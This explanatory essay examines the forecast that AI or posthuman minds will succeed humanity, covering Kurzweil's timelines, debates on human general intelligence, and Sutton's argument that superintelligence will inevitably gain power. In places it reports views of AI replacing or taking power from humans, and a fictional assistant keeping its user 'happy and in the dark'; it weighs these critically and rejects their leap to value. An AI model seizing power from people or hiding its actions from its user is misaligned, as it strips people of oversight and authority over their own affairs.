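# The passing of intelligence from humans to posthuman and AI minds, and what it means for human moral standing

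## What is the idea that intelligence will pass from humans to other minds?

Some scientists, inventors and philosophers expect humans to lose their place as the most intelligent beings on Earth, either to machines or to people whom technology has radically altered. Writers on the subject often call this "succession", and a *successor* is any kind of mind that takes over from humanity as the most capable and powerful. Intelligence here means *general intelligence*, the ability to learn and solve problems across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A *superintelligence* would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. A *posthuman* would be a being that descended from humans or began as one, with capacities far beyond any present human's.

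The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, gave the idea its best-known form. He describes the whole history of the universe as the growth of intelligence, which began in chemistry, passed through living things and their brains, reached humans, and will continue in humans who have merged with their machines. The idea is much older, though, and Kurzweil built on people who had each supplied a part of it.

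### From Butler to Vinge

In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than animals had. In his account, people still made all the improvements to machines, and he concluded that they were creating their own successors. He expected humans to become to machines roughly what horses and dogs are to humans.

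In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good described how machines could improve intelligence without people. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Kurzweil quotes Good's conclusion that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, but omits the rest of the sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

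Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, added the idea of inheritance. In *Mind Children* (1988), he presented future machines as humanity's offspring, which would inherit its skills and culture but not its genes. This made the end of biological humans sound like one generation giving way to the next. The Truthdig opinion essay *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a 1989 article in which Moravec "cheerfully concludes" that humanity has entered its final hundred years, and then suggests ways to help bring about its end.

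Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added the idea that there is a limit to what people can foresee. Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, summarizes Vinge's 1993 essay in three steps: people will build computers at least as intelligent as humans; those computers will quickly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent; and the world will then change so much that nobody today could recognize it. Vinge called this change the Singularity and the time after it the "post-human era".

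Kurzweil uses "singularity" more loosely than earlier writers did. The LessWrong post *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity is Near* points out that they meant the arrival of machine superintelligence, whereas he means a period in which technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. His version therefore needs evidence of a trend, which he looks for in the entire past, while Good and Vinge need only a machine that can improve on its own design.

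### The six epochs

Kurzweil describes evolution as the creation of patterns of increasing order and divides it into six epochs. Each epoch stores and processes information in its own way and uses that method to build the next epoch, a process he calls "indirection".

| Epoch | What holds the information | What it gives rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms and molecules | DNA |
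| 2. Biology | DNA | Brains |
| 3. Brains | Patterns in networks of neurons | Technology |
| 4. Technology | Designs of hardware and software | Machines that master the methods of biology, human intelligence included |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Human and machine thinking combined | A vastly larger, mostly nonbiological intelligence that spreads outward |
| 6. The universe "wakes up" | Matter and energy at large, reorganized for computation | |

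The meaning of "information processing" changes a great deal from row to row. In the first epoch, it means little more than that matter can form complicated structures. A carbon atom forms up to four bonds, so carbon compounds can take elaborate shapes, and a shape can represent information. DNA keeps a digital record of which evolutionary experiments worked. A brain takes in information through its senses and acts on it within a single lifetime. The human brain can also form abstract models, so a person can try out an action in thought before taking it. Technology stores information outside the body, on papyrus and later on hard drives, and eventually processes it there too.

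Kurzweil proposes "order" as the one thing that grows all the way down the table. In an earlier essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he defined order as how well information fits a purpose, which in biological evolution is survival. The definition has no unit, and nobody can say how much more order a hard drive has than a frog, so his charts of history instead plot the time between one milestone and the next.

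### The law of accelerating returns

The "law of accelerating returns" is Kurzweil's account of why the sequence of epochs speeds up, and the 2001 essay sets out the law's parts.

Kurzweil's argument starts from a feedback loop. Each stage of evolution produces better methods, which are then used to create the next stage, so the next stage takes less time. The rate of progress therefore rises exponentially, meaning that it multiplies by a constant factor in each period. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more money and effort into it, which increases the exponential rate itself. Kurzweil accepts that any particular method eventually reaches its limits, but holds that a new method then takes over (a "paradigm shift") and keeps the growth going. His main example is computing. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found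 a single rising curve through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only integrated circuits.

Kurzweil counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he applies the same law to both. Technology advances much faster, however. He says the most advanced mammals added about a cubic inch of brain matter every hundred thousand years, whereas computing capacity was doubling roughly every year.

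Kurzweil's most quoted number is his estimate that a century will bring "on the order of twenty thousand" years of progress, measured at the starting rate. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. Over *T* years that adds up to (10 / ln 2) × (2^(*T*/10) − 1) years of progress at the starting rate, or about 14,800 years for a full century. He also believes that the acceleration is itself accelerating, which would raise the total. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, and a "rate of progress" is much harder to measure than the speed of a computer.

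If the loop through money and effort works, the doubling time for computing speed per dollar should keep shrinking. In 2001 Kurzweil reported that speed per dollar had doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he put the doubling time at about sixteen months. Growth was still exponential, with a dollar buying about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, but the doubling time had stopped shrinking.

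Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, rejects the claim that growth is exponential. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, because its rate depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room remains. Kurzweil's answer is that a new S-curve starts whenever an old one flattens, but Modis responds that a chain of S-curves sits inside a larger one, which flattens too. This is reasonable as a general point, but it leaves open when growth will flatten. Modis's own forecasts show how hard that is to predict. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for a time at 33% of the population, but it rose past that figure without a pause.

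### The forecasts for 2029 and 2045

In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil repeated the prediction in 2024, noting that he had held to 2029 since 1999. He thinks passing requires the language and common sense of a human, and he has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor under stricter rules than usual. He expects that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud, and that by 2045 this will have enlarged their minds "many millions-fold". He now uses "the Singularity" to mean this enlargement.

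He has also put both forecasts more strongly. *Machines of Loving Grace (2025)* quotes him as saying that an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029, and that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045. An AI could converse like a human without being able to do everything a human can, so predicting both gives him some room to choose later which forecast to be judged by. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argues that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they are close to unfalsifiable.

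Still, at the end of 2026, the 2029 date no longer looks early. A 2018 survey of AI experts, which Kurzweil cites, gave an aggregate estimate of around 2060 for human-level machine intelligence, but by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had come down to 2029. The best AI systems now solve mathematical research problems that specialists had failed to solve, and they carry out long programming jobs with little help. The forecast may well come true before 2029 if it means matching experts at most intellectual work done at a desk, but it is still open if it means doing everything any human can do, including skilled manual work in unfamiliar places.

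None of this does much for 2045, which depends on surgery, nanotechnology and brain science as well as on AI.

### Did Kurzweil choose the milestones to fit the curve?

Kurzweil uses a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" to support his claim that a single process runs through the epochs. Each point is a milestone, such as the origin of life, the first mammals, agriculture or the personal computer. One axis shows how long ago the milestone happened and the other shows the time until the next one, both in powers of ten. The points lie close to a straight line, with the gaps shrinking from two billion years after the origin of life to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

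The main objection is that anyone who draws up such a list will produce the line unintentionally, because people know the recent past in more detail than the distant past. A list maker in 1600 would have included many events from the previous century that a list maker today compresses into "the Reformation". *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), by an anonymous blogger, shows how this could produce the line. Suppose someone spreads events evenly along a timeline marked 10 years ago, 100 years ago, 1,000 years ago and so on. Each event is then *c* times as far back as the next one, where *c* is a fixed number. If an event happened *T* years ago, the next happened *T*/*c* years ago, and the wait between them was *T* − *T*/*c*, which is always the same fraction of *T*. The list maker's habits are therefore enough to produce a straight line on Kurzweil's axes,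 whatever the actual pace of change.

Kurzweil had anticipated the charge. He wrote that the line does not depend on his own selection, because fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, all show the same acceleration.

That would be a strong reply if the lists were independent. They came from Modis, who had compiled them for two of his own articles. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explained how weak they were. One set had reached him without dates, and he had added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses. Only Sagan's list both covered the whole span and came with dates. The fifteenth list was the average of thirteen of the others. Even fifteen independent lists would share a bias, since people living at about the same time wrote all of them.

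Kevin Drum, in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), extended the chart's line to the present and found that the Singularity should already be arriving, not forty years off. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, added that a chart drawn in 1800 would have put the Singularity in 1800. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that the line cannot validly be extended when the time axis is logarithmic, and that "the only point of these graphs is that there has been acceleration". He is right about the mathematics, but this also means that the chart, which runs from the first cells to the World Wide Web, gives no date for what comes next. His dates have to rest on the trends in computing and related technologies.

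Others have tried to derive a date from the milestones anyway. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, converted the waits between milestones into a rate of milestones per year and found an almost perfect fit to a simple hyperbola, 2.054 / (2029 − *t*), where *t* is the calendar year. The formula becomes infinite in 2029. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gives 2027. Korotayev takes the fit as evidence of a real regularity in the evolution of complexity, though he expects a slowdown after the critical date, not an explosion. But the blogger's list maker would also produce a hyperbola. The constant of about 2 means that each milestone comes roughly halfway between the one before it and the end point. Modis's combined list has twenty-eight milestones, and halving fourteen billion years twenty-eight times leaves about fifty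 years. People spacing their examples this way between the Big Bang and living memory would therefore explain the close fit as easily as a law of nature would.

Technology has clearly sped up over the last few centuries, and the records of computing speed do not depend on which milestones someone chooses. But it is unproven that a single law of acceleration has held since the first atoms. Good's argument does not require such a law, because a machine's ability to redesign itself does not depend on the pace of earlier events such as the Cambrian explosion.

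### Merger, replacement and handover

"Succession" covers three different futures. In a *merger*, humans become posthuman by joining their brains to machines or moving their minds into them. In a *replacement*, separate artificial minds take humanity's place and humans die out. In a *handover*, humans live on but give AI the authority to direct society.

Kurzweil predicts that humans will merge with AI, so it will not be a competitor but "an extension of ourselves". He expects the added parts of the mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the original brain at first, and millions of times by 2045, which would soon make the biological share tiny. Whether someone would still be the same person after such a merger is a separate question.

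His timetable also leaves a gap between machines reaching human level in 2029 and brains joining the cloud some time in the 2030s. If the brain technology is delayed by twenty years and AI is not, there will be superhuman machines for a long time without merged humans who can keep up with them, and replacement and handover then become the futures to think about.

Kurzweil's own scheme also includes something like a handover, for the people who decline to merge. In 2005 he wrote that superhuman minds would seem to such people like "devoted servants", and that looking after these people would take only a trivial part of the minds' power. In a dialogue in the same book, a woman from 2004 worries that her machine assistant will decide to "keep her happy and in the dark". The machine assures her that she will be able to follow what it is doing if she really wants to, but she would have to be enhanced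 first.

Moravec's machines are a case of replacement. The Truthdig essay also puts in this category the hopes of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, who has written that AIs might "displace us from existence". The essay also accuses believers in merger of using the word "humanity" to hide a replacement. If the word includes posthumans, *Homo sapiens* could vanish without humanity going extinct. Kurzweil does use the word this way, since he holds that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological". That doesn't make his forecast wrong, but his assurance that civilization will "remain human" would hold even if no biological humans were left.

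### Moral standing, and three questions to keep apart

A being has *moral standing* if it matters morally for its own sake, and some beings may have more of it than others. Most people think that kicking a dog for fun wrongs the dog, even if the dog has no owner and nobody ever finds out. Cutting down a tree may also be wrong, for example if it belongs to a neighbour or shelters birds, but few people think this wrongs the tree. Most people consider harming a person more serious than doing the same harm to a dog, and they think a person has claims that a dog lacks, such as a claim to be asked before others make decisions on her behalf. On this common view, a tree has no moral standing, a dog has some, and a person has more. Philosophers dispute every part of that ranking, and successors would make it harder to settle, because they might be as far above people in intelligence as people are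 above dogs.

Three questions about succession are easy to confuse: what will happen, whether succession would be good, and what the new minds, or the people who build them, would owe to the humans already here. The evidence for the first comes from trends, engineering and politics.

Advocates often move from one of these claims to another within a sentence. Page, in the words Truthdig quotes, holds that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. "Natural" is a claim about where things are heading and "desirable" is a claim about value, and neither supports the other. Sutton argues that because succession is inevitable, people should not resist it, but people go to doctors to resist death even though it is inevitable in the end. Kurzweil's epochs can also lead readers from a prediction to a judgment of value. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, compares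 the scheme to an acorn growing into an oak, a process with a built-in goal, and he doubts that history has one. An acorn that becomes an oak has turned out well, so anyone who pictures the universe that way is assuming, without argument, that its outcome is good.

An outcome can also be good even if people wrong others to bring it about. A builder might be able to put a much better house on a plot where a family now lives, but he would still need to know whether he may knock down the old one and what he must first offer the family. Similarly, a future full of more capable minds could be better overall and still begin with a wrong to the humans who were in the way.

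## Are humans poor general intelligences?

People who expect succession assume that minds can be much more intelligent than humans. They have three independent reasons for thinking so. The first concerns how humans evolved, and the second what brains are made of. The third comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who denies that human intelligence is general at all.

### The first species over the line

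The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the evolutionary argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" and says they hold that position "because we got there first" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*).

Suppose that starting a technological civilization takes some minimum level of intelligence. Natural selection raises intelligence slowly, over hundreds of thousands of years, so a species that reaches the minimum will at first exceed it only slightly. Its members then begin to farm, write and build, and their knowledge grows far faster than their brains can evolve. About 12,000 years, or roughly 500 generations, separate the first farms from the first computers, which is too little time for selection to add much intelligence. The people who built the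 first computers therefore had nearly the same brains as the first farmers, whose intelligence was barely above the minimum.

The last step of the argument is weak. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, and for most of that time nobody farmed. If those early people were already intelligent enough for civilization, something else delayed it, perhaps an unstable climate or sparse populations, and humans may have been well above the minimum when it began. Intelligence may also have evolved mainly for dealing with other people and exceeded what technology requires. So "stupidest possible" is too strong. But natural selection didn't maximize intelligence either, because brains also had to meet other demands, such as using no more energy than the body could supply.

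Even if Bostrom is right that humans are near the lower limit of general intelligence, his argument doesn't establish how much higher intelligence can go. He addressed that question in an earlier essay for Edge, in 2009, pointing out that human brain power, unlike the speed of light, is not a constant of nature. Brains can be enhanced, and machines could in principle process information at least as efficiently as nervous systems.

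### Slow neurons and short lives

By Bostrom's figures, a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs two billion cycles a second. Most neurons fire well below their maximum, and *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* puts the typical rate in the cortex at a few spikes a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, whereas electronic pulses travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, according to *Towards Generalizing the Information Theory for Neural Communication*. An electronic signal could cover 200 kilometres in the millisecond that a nerve signal needs to cross a brain. A machine the size of a city could therefore synchronize its parts about as well as a brain does.

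These ratios overstate the gap because a brain performs many operations at once. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated in 1989 that it performs between 10<sup>12</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> logical operations a second, a range that *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) cites. One Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second, which is at the top of Merkle's range rather than millions of times above it. The chip draws about 700 watts, while a brain needs 20. The larger advantage of electronics is that a company can wire 100,000 such chips together, which nobody can do with brains.

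Humans are slowest at deliberate thought. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister studied activities such as typing, speaking, memorizing digits and solving Rubik's cubes, and concluded that people work at about 10 bits a second. In twenty questions, for example, a player takes a few seconds to think of an item, and twenty yes-or-no answers, or 20 bits, can pick it out from about a million. But the senses take in around a billion bits a second. The six million cones in one eye, at about 270 bits a second each, are enough to account for that.

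The figure of 10 bits a second is rough, since speech alone carries about 39, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes. The same paper describes a more serious objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who reply to Zheng and Meister that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the neurons in the nervous system. If they are right, people process information slowly in the kind of thinking they usually call intelligence, but much faster when controlling movements such as catching a ball.

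Deliberate thought is also limited to a few items at a time. The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind. Nelson Cowan later lowered the estimate to about four "chunks", or meaningful groups. Someone who knows the American emergency number and James Bond's code number, for example, can hold 911007 as two chunks instead of six digits. The limit varies with the material, and *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports spans of about eight for digits but only one or two for shaded cubes. When experimenters stop people from silently repeating the material, recall falls to about three chunks, according to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*. Writing things down overcomes much of this limit, but people consult notes far more slowly than a computer reads its memory.

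The length of a life also limits how much a person can read. Someone who reads two books a week for 70 years reads 7,280. William Gladstone, the British prime minister, claimed to have read 22,000. LeCun said in 2024 that a large language model trains on about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of text (words or parts of words), which would take a person 170,000 years to read. That figure is right for someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

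LeCun himself used the number to make almost the opposite point, that by the age of four a child has taken in about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes through the eyes, dozens of times as much data as all that text. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, a post that checks his figures, finds that the optic nerve may carry only a tenth of what he assumed. Either way, the child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model is trained on.

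Faster parts and more memory remove limits that schooling can't remove in humans, but they don't make a mind intelligent. A bad chess program still plays badly on a fast computer.

### LeCun and Hassabis on generality

In December 2025 LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence is "complete BS". He argued that people use it to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialized. Sullivan's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* quotes him as saying, "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion". He says this is because people can only think of problems they can grasp. He gave the example of chess, where choosing a good move means exploring a tree of possible continuations, and human memory is too small to search much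 of it.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it learns, but he holds that brains, like large AI models, are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory, and Hassabis says a brain could likewise learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

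LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary and that what counts is efficiency. He agreed that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said that people would be horribly inefficient at most of them. For example, if a chess program examines ten million positions in a second to choose a move, a person following its instructions by hand, at one position a minute, would take 19 years to choose the same move.

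LeCun is right that being able to compute anything in principle is a weak test of general intelligence, because an old home computer would also pass it if someone kept feeding it disks. But Hassabis has the better argument about the word "general", because people can be general in the ordinary sense without being the best at any one task.

### How many functions can a brain compute?

LeCun also offered a calculation based on Boolean functions, each of which assigns a 1 or a 0 to every possible pattern of inputs. A yes-or-no question about an image, such as whether it shows a cat, corresponds to one of these functions. With *n* inputs that are each on or off, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> patterns. Each pattern can receive either value, so there are 2 to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup> functions. Two inputs give 4 patterns and 16 functions, and three give 8 patterns and 256 functions.

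LeCun treated each of the million fibres in one optic nerve as on or off, which gives 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> patterns, or about 10<sup>301,030</sup>. The number of possible functions that assign on or off to each pattern is 2 raised to the number of patterns. He then estimated how many of these functions a brain could represent. A brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, which take 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits to describe at 32 bits each. That allows at most 2 to the power 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> different brains, which together can compute no more than that many functions, a vanishingly small share of the total.

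LeCun's figures are sound. In an earlier interview, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he gave 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> as the number of functions, when it is the number of patterns, but the December version is correct. His 32 bits is more than is needed for the strength of a synapse, which neuroscientists put at about 5 bits. But a full description must also record which of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons each synapse leads to, which takes about 37 bits. That makes 42 bits per synapse and about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits in all, close to his total. The conclusion would hold even if he were wrong by a factor of a trillion.

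But the same calculation applies to every possible mind. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick point out in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) that describing a typical Boolean function of more than 260 inputs takes more bits than there are atoms in the universe. The table gives the largest number of inputs for which a given amount of storage could hold an arbitrary Boolean function.

| Storage | Bits | Inputs it can fully cover |
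|---|---|---|
| One human brain, on LeCun's estimate | 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 51 |
| A million human brains | 3.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 71 |
| One bit on every atom in the universe | 10<sup>78</sup> | 259 |
| What one optic nerve would require | 10<sup>301,030</sup> | 1,000,000 |

This count can't show that humans are poor general intelligences compared with anything that could exist. LeCun uses it to call humans "ridiculously specialized", but by the same measure, so would be a computer made from the entire universe.

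Nearly all of these functions are worthless. A typical one is an enormous list of random answers, and someone who had seen its answers for a billion images would know nothing about its answer for the next. Lin and colleagues argue that the functions people care about belong to a tiny and very orderly class, because physics is orderly. For example, nearby points influence each other more than distant ones do, and the same laws hold everywhere. That order lets a network with millions of parameters sort photographs of cats and dogs, when a complete list of answers would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe. It doesn't fully explain the network's success, however. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that it leaves open how networks find the particular functions that recognize a dog from its pixels.

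LeCun has a better argument than the count. In the earlier interview, he imagines cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information still arrives, and the world is as orderly as before. But the visual cortex mostly connects neighbouring points, and the scrambling has scattered them. He is confident that the child would never see properly, though nobody has run this experiment. If he is right, there is an orderly, useful task that a human brain can't learn and a differently wired learner could. He suggests that heat may involve other such cases, because people register the motion of a gas's molecules only as temperature and pressure, and that motion might have structure they aren't built to notice. Examples like these could show that humans are narrow, but they have to be found one at a time.

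### What the no-free-lunch theorem averages over

The limit that Hassabis conceded comes from a family of results called "no free lunch" theorems. David Wolpert proved one of them in 1996, showing that all learning methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. For example, there are 256 functions that assign a yes or no to each of the eight possible patterns of three binary inputs. If a learner has seen the right answers for seven patterns, exactly two of these functions fit, and they give different answers for the eighth. If both are equally likely, every method of guessing the eighth answer is right half the time.

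The no-free-lunch argument depends on the assumption that all problems are equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, object that under this assumption past data is no evidence about new cases, so learning is ruled out from the start. Real problems don't resemble random draws. Data with a pattern can be compressed into a shorter description, and while at most one random string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, real data can often be shortened a great deal.

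Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether very different problems share enough structure for one learner to handle them. They rearranged tables of data on airline delays and advertising clicks into pictures and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still learned, and the researchers proved that much of this learning would carry over to new cases. They conclude that a single flexible learner with a bias toward simple explanations can succeed in many fields. So the no free lunch theorem doesn't rule out a mind that is general in the ordinary sense.

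"Universal intelligence", the thing Hassabis accused LeCun of mixing in, also has an exact definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, puzzle or situation that a computer could simulate. It sends the agent observations and rewards, the agent responds with actions, and the rewards can never add up to more than 1. An agent's intelligence is then

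Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> · *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and the sum runs over all environments. The weight halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Environments that amount to long lists of random answers get almost no weight.

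On this measure, humans may score badly or well, but their inability to compute most functions hardly lowers their score. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure finds *K* in every case. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects giving simple ones more weight. Without some weighting, though, the measure would face the no-free-lunch problem again.

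### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In February 2026 LeCun and three co-authors extended his view into a proposal that researchers give up artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it, since a program that beats him is not particularly hard to write.

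They require a definition of AGI to be consistent and to describe something feasible and measurable, and they find that the popular ones all fail. Hassabis has defined AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. They call this inconsistent, because a definition that stops at human abilities and leaves out physical tasks isn't general. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. That seems unfair, because Legg and Hutter's measure is a scale, and a scale is useful even if nothing reaches the top.

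Their own target, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", is a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Legg and Hutter had similarly described intelligence in 2007 as adapting and learning as fast as the problem allows.

Goldfeder and colleagues undo much of the case against human generality by counting only "useful" tasks. They do this to exclude an endless supply of pointless tasks, and they leave others to define "useful". But the share of tasks humans can do looked tiny only because the pointless ones were included. Without them, Goldfeder and colleagues would have to show that humans fail at a large part of the useful tasks, and they offer only a few examples, such as chess and echolocation. A system that met their definition would also be a superintelligence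 in the ordinary sense.

They argue that, in practice, specialists beat generalists because effort spent on one task is not available for another. For example, they would not use the same AI to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins. Laboratory tests showed signs that some of these proteins attached to their targets, but specialized biology models still helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

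### Humans and AI at the end of 2026

In May 2026 LeCun still said that current language models are not intelligent, because real intelligence shows in what someone does without knowing the answer beforehand. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* also reports the view of Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project. He said he would probably have called the 2026 models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still could not learn from experience or make real breakthroughs.

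On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged that the proof contains a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Later that month, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve a basic logic puzzle called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Researchers had built many other results on that assumption (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). In November, AI systems proved that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. It is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, which remains unsolved.

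Nobody knew these answers beforehand, so the results meet LeCun's own test. By October, he was saying that current AI merely replays accumulated human knowledge except in mathematics and software, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean news report. The results also bear on Bostrom's argument, because machines would not have solved so many of mathematicians' hardest problems within weeks if mathematicians had been close to the limit of what any mind can do. However, humans posed the problems, and the machines learned their mathematics from human work.

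A person can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee, but no robot can yet do this reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Robots do better at a single job they have practised. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports 96% success for a humanoid that picked and packed car parts at Mercedes-Benz.

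The evidence from driving is mixed. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports Waymo's finding that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That same month, California barred the cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure.

This pattern fits both Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection and the older observation known as Moravec's paradox, that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for computers, while tasks people find easy, such as walking, are often hard for them. Animals have been moving about for hundreds of millions of years, while formal mathematics is a few thousand years old and relies on slow, deliberate thought. AI overtook humans first at the tasks for which evolution had prepared them least. That supports LeCun's claim that evolution shaped human abilities unevenly,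 but it falls short of showing that people are not general, since the same species can both do mathematics and make coffee.

Intelligence can therefore exceed the human level, and in some fields machines already do. Comparing abilities cannot show whether greater intelligence brings power or higher moral standing. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, accepts that AI may surpass humans on almost every measure but denies that it would have a rightful claim to lead, because he thinks ethics must rest on feelings that only a biological nervous system can have. He asserts this more than he proves it, but he is right that a claim to lead needs more than ability. For example, a chess program on a phone can beat Magnus Carlsen, but nobody concludes that this gives it authority over him or lowers his moral standing.

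## Is it inevitable that other minds will take over?

Richard Sutton thinks that superior intelligence does bring power, and that succession is therefore certain. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards by trial and error. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he sets out an argument with four steps:

1. Humanity has no government or shared view that could settle how the world should be run.
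2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that AI or technologically augmented humans will succeed present humans, so his forecast covers merger as well as replacement and handover. Patel accepted all four steps without argument, but they are not equally strong.

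### How strong is each step?

Although Sutton is right that nobody governs the world, holding back a technology takes only an agreement among those able to build it. Only a handful of companies can build the most advanced AI, nearly all of them in the United States and China, and governments have power over them. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House intervened in the release of Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, although it had no specific authority to block a release and Anthropic could in theory have refused. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Neither action stopped Anthropic from developing stronger models.

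Sutton's argument gets stronger with time. If the price of computing keeps halving every sixteen months, as Kurzweil estimates, a training run that costs a billion dollars today will cost a million in about thirteen years. An agreement that now has to bind a few companies would then have to bind thousands.

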